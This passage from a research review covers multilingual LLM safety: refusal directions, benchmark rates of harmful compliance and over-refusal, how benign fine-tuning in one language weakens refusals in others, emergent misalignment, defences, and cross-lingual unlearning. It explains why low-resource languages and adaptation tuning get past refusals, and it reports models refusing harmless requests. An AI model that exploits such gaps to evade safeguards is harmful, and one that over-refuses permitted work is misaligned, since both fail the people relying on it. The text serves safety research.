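However, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores. Suppose that harmful English requests score about 8, harmless ones about 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If every score is 4 points lower in Swahili, harmful requests score 4 and harmless ones −2. The gap is the same as in English, but the model refuses neither kind. Consistent with this, strengthening the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger change than high-resource ones.

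Aziz and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. They strengthened the direction when the classifier marked a request as harmful and weakened it otherwise. In the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose to 67.2 percent, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8 to 12.7 percent.

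A weak or shifted signal accounts for many of the original failures, but the causes of the remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier had missed 94 percent of the harmful requests that the model still answered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier had caught 68 percent of them, but the model answered even with the stronger direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the failures were split evenly between these two causes.

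In this test, the harmful requests came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so a direction could separate the two by topic without representing harm. The best Gemma classifiers also worked on two other safety datasets, with balanced accuracies of 90 and 93 percent, so their success did not depend on one set of requests. Comparing harmful and harmless requests on the same topic would be a stricter check.

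*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives a similar account of a mixture-of-experts model tested in English and several Indian languages. Its middle layers separated harmful from harmless requests using a signal shared across the languages, though stronger in English. The change that accompanied a refusal was nearly orthogonal to this signal and grew largest in the late layers. The model could therefore detect harm in every language but refuse more reliably in some than in others. If other models work this way, English safety tuning should carry over to other languages more when it strengthens the shared signal than when it mainly changes how late layers produce English refusals.

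### How current models perform

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on 200 harmful requests and their translations into 59 other languages. They replaced the harmful terms in each request with labelled blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks in the target language. Filling the same blanks with harmless terms produced matched requests that a model should answer. The table gives compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, in percent:

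| Model | Harmful: original English | Harmful: translated | Harmless: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Olmo has the clearest gap, since it complied with none of the 200 requests in English. Llama shows the opposite pattern. The columns are not perfectly comparable, since refilling the blanks changes the content of a request as well as its language. Neuwinger and colleagues also tried filling the blanks with local groups, events and institutions. This lowered compliance in five of seven models, but models also complied with some requests they had refused when the blanks held generic terms.

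A low compliance rate can also mean that a model did not understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined replies that models gave to harmful requests without using an available tool. For Qwen-2.5-3B, only about a fifth of these replies in Lao and Haitian Creole were refusals. In most of the others, the model misunderstood the request or avoided answering in that language. The sample was small, but it shows why a score should count refusals and failures to understand separately.

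Gemma-4-31B complied with only 4.2 percent of translated requests on average in the 60-language test. But in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, it directly answered between 1.7 and 24.5 percent of harmful requests, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports only a pooled result for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and to 99.53 percent with the claude.ai system prompt. If each language had the same number of requests and all the failures without a system prompt were in one language, that language's failure rate would be 37 percent. That is unlikely, but the pooled figures don't rule it out. They also don't cover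 languages with as little text as Yoruba or Igbo.

The scoring method matters too. On harmful requests in Yoruba, Wang and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B complied 57 percent of the time, while Aziz and colleagues found that it refused 67 percent of the time. Both used versions of the same dataset, but Wang's team translated the answers into English before classifying them, while Aziz's team used a multilingual model as the judge. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

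### Do refusals of harmless requests spread too?

*PowerBench* (2026) notes that, in earlier benchmarks, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (over-refusal). A shared refusal mechanism could carry this tendency from one language to another. In the invented example with scores, lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 would make the model refuse harmful Swahili requests, which score 4, but also any harmless request in either language that scores between 3 and 5.

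Neuwinger and colleagues measured both kinds of refusal while tuning models on harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages. They first trained each model on example answers, then applied DPO to pairs of its own answers. The results in the 60-language test, in percent, were:

| | Measure | Original | After example answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Complied with harmful | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
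| | Refused harmless | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Complied with harmful | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| | Refused harmless | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Complied with harmful | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| | Refused harmless | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |

Safety improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included. Over-refusal rose in all three models after the first stage, and DPO removed most of the increase in Llama but only about a third of it in Olmo. The true over-refusal rates are probably somewhat lower, because human raters agreed that a request was harmless in only 65 percent of the cases they checked. Tuning also reduced the models' mathematical ability. Llama's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 84.0 to 68.5 percent.

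These experiments show that multilingual tuning can cause over-refusal in many languages, but not that over-refusal spreads from one language to another. Testing that directly would require tuning a model in English alone and then giving it matched harmless requests in other languages. Zhang and colleagues tuned models in English alone, but they measured only compliance with harmful requests. Their evidence on over-refusal is a few examples, such as a model that still gives a recipe for a "chocolate bomb" dessert.

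Harmless requests can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety tuning. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8 percent of harmless ones. These similar rates suggest that the model could hardly tell the two apart, or that the judge counted confused answers as refusals. In Swahili, Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2 percent of harmful requests and only 1.0 percent of harmless ones, so neither problem is inevitable in a lower-resource language.

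Over-refusal can also be high in high-resource languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied requests to rewrite hateful text in a harmless form, which models sometimes refuse because of the text. False refusals were substantially more common in Spanish, and sentence length did not explain them. The study suggests that informal or idiomatic language may be responsible.

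Some differences between languages may reflect a developer's choices about particular topics. *PowerBench* cites a finding that Chinese-made models are more likely to refuse questions about China's politics when asked in Chinese than in English. Its own requests did not concern Chinese politics, and the models refused them about as often in Chinese as in the average language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that what a model should refuse can depend on culture and law. A safety rule learned from English examples could therefore spread to another language and still be wrong for some people who speak it.

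## Can later fine-tuning in one language weaken safety in another?

Fine-tuning a model on harmless text in one language can make it answer harmful requests in another more often, although the effect varies widely between models and is easy to overestimate. Many organizations take an open model that already refuses harmful requests and train it further on their own data, for example to help customers in Portuguese. Any loss of safety from this training is unintended.

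Harmless fine-tuning in one language could weaken safety in another because the model complies in every example. Under the gradient approximation used earlier, a step on a Portuguese example raises the loss on an English refusal if the dot product of the two gradients is negative. A negative dot product is plausible if the model uses the same mechanism in both languages to choose between answering and refusing. Poppi et al. (2025) found that deliberately harmful fine-tuning in one language can weaken refusals in others, which suggests that languages share safety mechanisms.

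### Harmless examples in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, generated 1,000 English instructions with answers, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They took six models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and tuned each one separately on each of the nine languages, using three random seeds and two lengths of training. This gave 324 tuned models. With the six originals and 27 models from a check on training settings, there were 357 in total.

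The team tested each model on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of its tuning. Native speakers corrected the translated requests. The team translated non-English answers into English, and a grading model judged whether the answers complied. These tests cover the diagonal and the English column of the score matrix from the first section, so they can show whether Portuguese tuning affects English, but not whether it affects Hindi.

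After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance in English barely changed after English tuning and generally fell after tuning in other languages, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the increase in Portuguese. Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, complied more in English after tuning in any of the nine languages, but its compliance in the tuning language rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.

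The check on training settings gives exact figures for the smallest model in each family. The team trained adapters of a kind called LoRA, which replace a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r)·BA,

where training changes only the small matrices A and B. A larger α/r makes the same adapter change the model more. The main experiments used a ratio of 8, and the check used 2. The table gives compliance with harmful requests, in percent:

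| Model | Tuned in | English: before | English: ratio 2 | English: ratio 8 | Tuning language: before | Tuning language: ratio 2 | Tuning language: ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | | | |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | | | |
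| | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | | | |
| | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

With the stronger setting, Portuguese and Hindi tuning weakened Gemma's and Llama's refusals in English more than English tuning did. The gentler setting usually had a smaller effect, and Llama's compliance in English barely changed after English tuning. Qwen instead complied with fewer harmful requests in both languages.

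In two thirds of cases, after tuning in a language other than English, a model's compliance in that language rose by a larger factor than its compliance in English did after tuning in English. These factors can mislead because compliance outside English usually started lower. Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose by a factor of 2.5 in Hindi and 2.2 in English, but that was 25 percentage points in Hindi and 35 in English.

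### Weaker safety or better comprehension?

The low starting rates also make the increases harder to interpret, because low compliance may partly reflect poor comprehension. Tuning in the same language could improve comprehension, and so raise compliance, without weakening refusals. Hawkins and colleagues mention this possibility.

Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* tested Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on harmful prompts that mixed two languages. The model refused 66 percent of the prompts and gave confused answers to another 30 percent, for instance because it treated the prompt as a translation exercise. A test that sorted answers only into safe and unsafe would have rated the model 96 percent safe. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how difficult a language is to process separately from how robust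 a model's refusals are. It reports that 22 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

After tuning in Portuguese, Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful English requests more than doubled, while its compliance with harmless ones changed little, so better comprehension can't explain the rise. It is less clear whether better comprehension explains the fourfold rise in Gemma-3-4B's compliance with harmful Portuguese requests, because the harmless requests used for comparison were in English.

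A fall in compliance can be misleading too. After tuning, Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests but also with fewer harmless ones, so it had probably become worse in general rather than safer. After five passes over the data, models' compliance often fell to zero, which the team attributes to a collapse of the models' abilities.

Translation adds some error. Back-translation preserved the meaning of at least 91 percent of sampled answers in six languages, but only 74 percent in Irish and Tagalog. In the training data, 17 percent of the sampled Irish examples were inaccurate, compared with at most 2 percent in any other language. Hawkins and colleagues argue that a grader can usually recognize compliance without a perfect translation. That seems right for clear refusals but less so for garbled answers.

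### Ability scores and changes inside the models

Changes in general ability did not predict changes in safety, so a good ability score after tuning is little reassurance that a model is safe. On a shortened test of general knowledge, Gemma-3-1B's scores tended to rise along with its compliance with harmful requests. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while scores fell. In Gemma-3-4B and the Qwen models, compliance generally fell while scores stayed level or rose.

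Hawkins and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the models' representations. For each model, they computed a direction v from 44 harmful and 44 harmless English prompts, in much the same way as Wang and colleagues' refusal direction, at a layer about 80 percent of the way through the network. Its drift is

Δv = v_tuned − v_original.

They reduced the drifts to the two dimensions in which the tuned models varied most and measured how far each model had moved from its original.

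English tuning produced the largest drift in five of the six models, but often left compliance close to its starting level. Tuning in other languages often produced less drift but a larger change in behaviour. In both Llama models, compliance increased most when drift was smallest. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small drifts were associated with more refusals. The researchers suggest that small disturbances leave a model uncertain, and that model families differ in whether they then tend to comply or refuse.

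This explanation is speculative. English tuning changed the prompts' representations most, which is unsurprising because all 88 prompts were in English. Distance also doesn't measure the direction of a shift, and a large shift unrelated to refusal could do less harm than a small one that weakens refusal.

### Korean refusals after training without Korean

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested more pairs of languages. They tuned Tiny Aya on 1,800 harmless examples, divided equally among English, Korean and Chinese, then gave it 291 harmful requests in each language and in Swahili. An automatic classifier, or guard, labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and separately flagged unsafe or borderline content. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent and percentage points:

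| | Refused: before | Refused: change | Flagged: before | Flagged: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.1 | −5.3 | 6.9 | +0.9 |
| Korean | 59.8 | −10.3 | 5.2 | +12.7 |
| Chinese | 66.3 | −8.1 | 8.6 | +4.4 |
| Swahili | 50.9 | −9.3 | 6.2 | +0.3 |

The share of flagged Korean answers rose even without Korean training data. When the team replaced the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones, the guard still flagged more than 18 percent of Korean answers in every run. Training on just 600 examples in English, Korean or Chinese alone raised the Korean rate by 7 to 12 points. After the original three-language tuning, the rate also rose by 8 to 12 points in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, none of which were in the training data.

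The cause of the differences between languages is unknown, but a shared refusal mechanism could produce them. In the earlier example with scores, the model refuses requests above 5. If harmful requests score 8 in English and 6 in Korean, tuning that lowers every score by 2 makes it answer only the Korean ones. Refusals did fall less in English than in the other three languages. In Swahili they fell almost as much as in Korean, but the guard flagged hardly any more answers. The model may have been unable to give useful harmful answers in Swahili, or the guard may have missed them, since it agreed with human labels less often in that language.

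The guard also overestimated the damage in Korean. In one run, the share of answers it flagged rose by 14.1 points. Three native speakers from outside the team and one of the researchers read answers without knowing which came from the tuned model. The native speakers found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, and the researcher found no clear rise. The guard's flag rate on Korean answers to harmless requests was also 5.5 points higher for the tuned model. If that increase was entirely false alarms, and false alarms rose equally on harmful requests, the 12.7-point rise in the table would shrink to 7.2.

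General damage to the model explains only part of the rise in the Korean rate. The tuned model became worse at following ordinary instructions, with its score falling from 6.3 to 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. But random weight changes of the same size left the Korean rate almost unchanged, so the rise depended on what the training taught the model. Tuning on news summaries in the same three languages improved the model's summaries but still raised the Korean rate by 4.5 points.

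Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the main experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. The share of Korean answers that were flagged rose from 19.2 to 40.3 percent, with no clear change in English, but only two of four human readers found a rise. The team considers the effect likely but not established.

### Adapting a model to a new language

Developers improving a model in a particular language usually train on far more than 1,800 examples. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They tested each copy on harmful requests in the language it was tuned on. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 46.0 to 53.9 percent in Llama and from 41.4 to 51.9 percent in Qwen.

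Most of these increases came from Korean, where the rate rose by 20 points in Llama and 34 points in Qwen, compared with 0.5 to 7 points in the other three languages. Llama's learning rate was at least six times higher for Korean than for the other languages, which may explain part of the difference. Learning rate can't explain the difference in Qwen, because Qwen used the same one for Korean, Bengali and Telugu.

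The Swahili figures are especially uncertain. One automatic judge rated 55.9 percent of the original Llama's Swahili answers unsafe, and another rated 14.7 percent unsafe. On a sample of 50 prompts, the two judges agreed with human labels 64 and 70 percent of the time.

Shin and Hwang did not test their adapted models in English. *BYOL* (2026) adapted Gemma-3 to Chichewa and Māori, and the adapted models scored worse than the original on English tests of bias and toxicity. Merging the adapted models' weights with the original's preserved the original's behaviour on these tests, but *BYOL* warns that this is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training on harmless data in a new language, or even an invented one, also weakened safety.

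Models adapted to a region are not always less safe. In *IndoSafety* (2025), Sailor2, a model for Southeast Asian languages, gave more unsafe answers than any other model tested (36.7 percent on one test set). But in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), the SEA-LION models, adapted to the same region, gave safe answers in local cultural scenarios more often than the models they were built from. The outcome probably depends on what safety data the developers included. Safety tuning with *IndoSafety*'s training data substantially reduced Sailor2's unsafe answers, and training in standard Indonesian also made answers safer in related local languages.

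### Misbehaviour learned in English

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, can also make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied this effect, called emergent misalignment. They distinguish it from a loss of refusals because the affected models usually still refuse explicitly harmful requests. A test of compliance alone could therefore miss the problem.

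*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, tested whether the effect crosses languages. After narrow harmful training in English, Tiny Aya models misbehaved to some extent in all eight languages tested, from Portuguese to Yoruba. The misbehaviour was strongest in languages whose representations overlapped most with a direction the paper associates with misalignment. This fits the idea of a mechanism shared across languages, like the refusal direction.

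However, emergent misalignment is sensitive to incidental features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it but found that the quick recovery reported after good training largely reflected differences in response length. Proposed internal signs of misalignment also did not consistently match the models' behaviour. Differences in answer length or style between languages could similarly distort comparisons of how far misbehaviour spreads.

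### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

A simple defence is to mix examples of refusals into the new training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues used 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals, in English, Korean and Chinese, and included either one or five copies of each. They compared this with SafeGrad, which works like PCGrad but removes the part of each training step that would make the refusals less likely. The table averages two of their runs, in percent:

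| | Harmful Korean requests: flagged answers | Harmless English requests: refused | Harmless Korean requests: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5.2 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Ordinary tuning | 17.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| SafeGrad | 8.9 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| One copy of the refusals | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.4 |
| Five copies of the refusals | 6.2 | 15.0 | 10.6 |

Five copies nearly restored the original rate of flagged Korean answers, but the model then refused more harmless requests. SafeGrad gave slightly less protection without increasing refusals of harmless requests. It also raised refusals of harmful Swahili requests to 4.6 points above the original model's rate, although none of the refusal examples were in Swahili. No human readers checked the answers from either defence. The refusal examples also came from the same benchmark as the test requests, which probably made the test easier.

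Shin and Hwang tried two methods: mixing 2,000 English safety examples into each language's training data, and merging two separately tuned models, one trained on the new language and one on the English safety data. To merge the models, they calculated how much each kind of training had changed each layer's weights relative to their original size. They took each layer from the model where it made up a clearly larger share of the total change, and averaged the two versions if the shares were similar. Safety training often changed the middle layers most, while language training changed the early and late ones, although this pattern was weaker in Bengali and Swahili.

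These are the rates of unsafe answers, in percent, according to the first of their two judges:

| Model | Language | Original | Language tuning | With English safety data | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 37.8 | 57.9 | 37.1 | 12.8 |
| | Bengali | 42.8 | 50.0 | 32.7 | 31.2 |
| | Swahili | 55.9 | 58.5 | 42.6 | 48.8 |
| | Telugu | 47.4 | 49.3 | 42.2 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 10.7 | 44.6 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
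| | Bengali | 32.0 | 36.8 | 34.0 | 26.3 |
| | Swahili | 72.9 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 74.3 |
| | Telugu | 50.0 | 52.8 | 52.1 | 45.5 |

English safety data protected all four languages in Llama, but in Qwen it made a large difference only in Korean. Merging worked better on average and kept general test scores close to those of the language-tuned models. Neither method helped Qwen in Swahili, nor did tuning on the English safety data alone.

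Defences that work for one round of fine-tuning may not be enough for several. *SafeAnchor* (2026) tuned a Llama-2 model on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 24.9 without protection, to 50.9 with safety examples mixed in, to 54.3 with SafeGrad, and to 81.6 with *SafeAnchor*'s own method. The rounds differed in subject rather than language, but a developer who adds one language after another could see a similar decline.

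## How does a language's share of the training data change the answer?

Unlearning a fact in English often weakens it in other languages more than unlearning it in those languages weakens it in English. Several research teams have suggested that this is because English usually has the largest share of the training data. The pattern has many exceptions, though, and no published experiment seems to have varied a language's share and then intervened in the resulting models.

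### English compared with other source languages

In Qwen2.5-7B, Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning in Turkish lowered the English score by only 16 points, compared with the 55-point drop in Turkish already described. The table gives the drops for English and each of the other four languages, with 95 percent confidence intervals over five choices of which authors to forget. The model had always learned the facts only in the language it was tested in.

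| Other language | Unlearned in English, tested in the other language | Unlearned in the other language, tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 55 ± 8 | 16 ± 13 |
| German | 41 ± 8 | 17 ± 7 |
| Russian | 10 ± 3 | 13 ± 6 |
| Chinese | 0 ± 7 | 7 ± 9 |

English had a clear advantage only over Turkish and German, which share its script. Xiang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to pretraining coverage, but Chinese, which they count as well covered like English, was a weak source. Unlearning in Chinese lowered scores in the other four languages by 8 points on average, compared with 27 for English, 14 for German, 9 for Russian and 5 for Turkish.

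The difference between English and Turkish also doesn't seem to come from how easily the model could retrieve the facts. The model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 33 points higher on English questions when told to answer in Turkish. With the languages swapped, the gain was 27 points. Across all 20 pairs, such gains did predict how far unlearning spread (a correlation of 0.50), but for English and German they predicted the opposite of what happened.

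Shao and colleagues report a more extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B. Unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference left the English score on the forgotten facts at 0.519, but unlearning in English with the same method left the Bengali score at only 0.009. With gradient ascent, unlearning in English or Japanese brought scores close to zero in all ten languages, whereas unlearning in Arabic left an average of 0.221 in the other nine. Data share probably does not explain why English and Japanese gave similar results, since Llama's training text almost certainly contained far more English than Japanese. Gradient ascent also does so much general damage that its results may mostly reflect how quickly unlearning in each language ruins the model.

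Lizzo and Heck found that forgetting transferred better from English than into it, and suggest that English's larger share of the training data is the likely reason. In Llama 3 and Aya-23, forget quality with their method, UNLEARN, was higher from English into every other language than in reverse. Some of these differences mean little. In Llama 3, for example, forget quality was 0.197 from English to Spanish and 0.182 in reverse, and both values pass the test. In the newer Llama 4, forget quality was higher from Spanish to English (0.254) than from English to Spanish (0.204).

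### Well-represented languages in general

Farashah and colleagues tested ten source languages, enough to check whether well-represented languages other than English also spread forgetting further. The table shows their published scores on the forgotten facts, averaged over the nine languages not used for unlearning. Scores were about 0.94 before unlearning, and a lower score means forgetting spread further. The resource classes come from a general classification in which class 5 languages have the most text.

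| Source language | Resource class | NPO | Gradient difference | GradDiff-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| French | 5 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Japanese | 5 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Russian | 4 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Farsi | 4 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Korean | 4 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Hindi | 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
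| Indonesian | 3 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Resource class predicts very little here. With gradient difference, the average is 0.59 for class 5, 0.58 for class 4 and 0.62 for class 3. Arabic is in the top class but was among the three weakest sources with every method, while Indonesian, in the lowest class tested, was among the four strongest.

English did not have a consistent advantage in this model either. With GradDiff-KL, unlearning in English lowered the score in the other languages by 0.51 on average, while unlearning in those languages lowered the English score by 0.65. With the other two methods, the two effects were about equal. Farashah and colleagues point to Russian in particular. Unlearning in English left 38 percent of the Russian score, while unlearning in Russian left only 20 percent of the English score. They also describe the effect of Arabic unlearning on Farsi as marginal,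 but in their table the Farsi score falls from 0.91 to 0.41.

Other interventions can also spread into English from languages with less training text. Ifergan and colleagues' Hebrew edits reached English slightly more often than their English edits reached Hebrew. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiments, harmless fine-tuning in Hindi weakened the English refusals of some small models more than harmless fine-tuning in English did. Many models have weak refusals in low-resource languages, but this shows how safe a model is in each language, not where an intervention spreads.

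### Resource level or similarity?

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn*, give resource level a central role. They trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B on 10,000 accurate English news articles and 2,000 articles with false details. Each copy saw the false articles in a different language: English, one of four high-resource languages (German, French, Chinese and Russian) or one of four low-resource languages (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian). The team then used gradient difference to unlearn the false details and counted how many of 100 questions still produced them. When the false articles were not in English, the number of false answers changed as follows:

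| Language of the questions | Unlearning in English | Unlearning in the language of the false articles |
|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | +11% |
| Language of the false articles | −55% | −97% |
| High-resource languages | −63% | Little change |
| Low-resource languages | Smaller fall, sometimes a rise | −84% |

Lu and Koehn base their explanation of the pattern on the language of the model's answers. Even for questions about the accurate articles, 19 percent of answers to questions in low-resource languages contained text in the language of the false articles, compared with 3 percent for high-resource languages. They infer that the model answers questions in high-resource languages using knowledge it has transferred between languages, but relies on knowledge still tied to the original text for questions in low-resource ones. Unlearning with a forget set half in English and half in the language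 of the false articles removed nearly all the false answers in every language.

The 84 percent figure calls for some caution because unlearning in the language of the false articles badly damaged the model. When the team repeated the procedure on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell from 0.77 to 0.30 in Chinese and from 0.30 to 0.07 in Hausa. Unlearning in English did much less harm, leaving accuracy at 0.67 in Chinese and 0.27 in Hausa. The retain set seems to have been in English in both cases, so it did not directly protect the model's abilities in other languages. Some of the false answers in low-resource languages may therefore have disappeared because the model could no longer answer well in those languages.

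The study's results also conflict with later work on joint unlearning by Xiang and colleagues and by Lizzo and Heck, in which adding source languages made forgetting spread further. In the study, unlearning in 20 languages that did not include English or the language of the false articles increased false answers by 30 percent in English and by 117 percent in low-resource languages.

Farashah and colleagues argue that resource level alone cannot explain how forgetting spreads. In their charts, which order languages by resource class, forgetting did not spread mainly through high-resource languages. Similarity in syntax was the best predictor they found, though a weak one. The correlation was lower still for similarity in the set of sounds a language uses (0.22 to 0.30) and for other phonological similarity (0.12 to 0.17).

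Similarity can't explain differences between directions, however, because English is exactly as similar to Turkish as Turkish is to English. Let D(s,t) be the drop in language t after unlearning in language s. It has two parts:

D(s,t) = ½[D(s,t) + D(t,s)] + ½[D(s,t) − D(t,s)].

The first part is the same in both directions, and similarity could account for it. The second changes sign when the languages swap roles, so explaining it requires a factor that differs between the two languages, such as data share. In Xiang and colleagues' results for English and Turkish, the first part is 35.5 points and the second is 19.5. Similarity and data share could therefore both matter, and a correlation between similarity and D(s,t) isn't evidence that data share has no effect on the difference between directions.

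Lu and Koehn found that similarity between languages also didn't reliably predict how well unlearning in one would carry over to the other. Unlearning in Dutch removed 27 false answers that the model had learned from German articles, but unlearning in Hindi removed only 3 that it had learned from Urdu. Script may be part of the reason, since German and Dutch share one but Hindi and Urdu do not.

### One language in two scripts

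Lizzo and Heck's tests with romanized Hindi change the script but keep the language the same. The table shows UNLEARN's forget quality in both directions (a score above 0.1 is a pass).

| Model | English to Hindi, Devanagari | English to Hindi, Latin letters | Hindi to English, Devanagari | Hindi to English, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.040 | 0.174 | 0.002 | 0.112 |
| Aya-23 | 0.040 | 0.149 | 0.008 | 0.134 |
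| Llama 4 | 0.085 | 0.095 | 0.001 | 0.159 |

In Llama 3 and Aya-23, forgetting failed the test in both directions without Latin letters and passed with them. The pattern was similar for Chinese in Aya-23, where forget quality from English was 0.046 in Chinese characters and 0.153 in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters.

The models' starting abilities could explain part of this. Before unlearning, Llama 3 had a utility of 0.53 in romanized Hindi and 0.41 in Devanagari, and Aya-23 was also better in romanized Hindi. Llama 4 was worse in romanized Hindi (0.40 against 0.47), and the advantage of Latin letters nearly disappeared for Llama 4 when the team unlearned in English. But when they unlearned in Hindi, Latin letters still worked far better for Llama 4, which its starting ability can't easily explain.

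A language's share of the training data probably doesn't explain why forgetting spreads to English better from romanized text than from the usual script. Models are likely to have seen more Hindi in Devanagari than in Latin letters, and whole documents in pinyin are rare. If a larger share were the main reason that forgetting spreads, it should have spread better from the usual scripts. In Aya-23, unlearning in Chinese characters gave a forget quality of 0.0005 in English, compared with 0.086 for pinyin. Both values fail the test, but pinyin came much closer to passing. Romanized text probably shares more word fragments with English, including parts of the authors' names.

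### Why public models can't isolate data share

Developers rarely publish the share of each language in their training data. Some, including the developers of Apertus, give a total for all languages other than English, which doesn't separate Arabic from Japanese. Researchers therefore use substitutes. Xiang and colleagues sort languages into high and low coverage. Farashah and colleagues use resource classes, which describe how much text a language has in general rather than how much of it went into Aya-Expanse. A language's share of the training data can differ considerably from its share of available text if a developer balances the languages or removes a lot of low-quality text in one of them.

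Even if we knew the exact shares, we couldn't isolate their effect by comparing English with the other languages, because English differs from them in too many other ways. It uses the Latin script, as many of them do, and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) usually split it into fewer pieces than Hindi or Bengali. The benchmarks in these studies were also written in English and then translated. Farashah and colleagues note that their model's general ability was highest in English, and that they couldn't tell how much of this was due to English being the original language of the test.

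A model's starting ability in each language is another difficulty. Farashah's and Shao's teams reduced it by teaching their models every fact in every test language, so the languages differed in their share of pretraining, but the facts were equally common in all of them. In real training data, a local politician's birthplace may appear thousands of times in Indonesian and hardly ever in English. These experiments don't show whether the language's share of the data matters more than how often the fact appears in that language.

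### Exact copies of one language

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, avoided most of these problems by training models on two copies of English. They duplicated the model's vocabulary so that each word fragment had a different token in each copy. Each passage appeared in only one copy. The copies had identical grammar and meaning but no tokens in common, and the model had no direct indication that they were the same language.

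The team trained models with 85 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens of English books and varied each copy's share of the training data. The separate model in the table was trained only on the text that the main model received in the second copy. The cosines compare equivalent tokens or passages in the two copies.

| | 50% and 50% | 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
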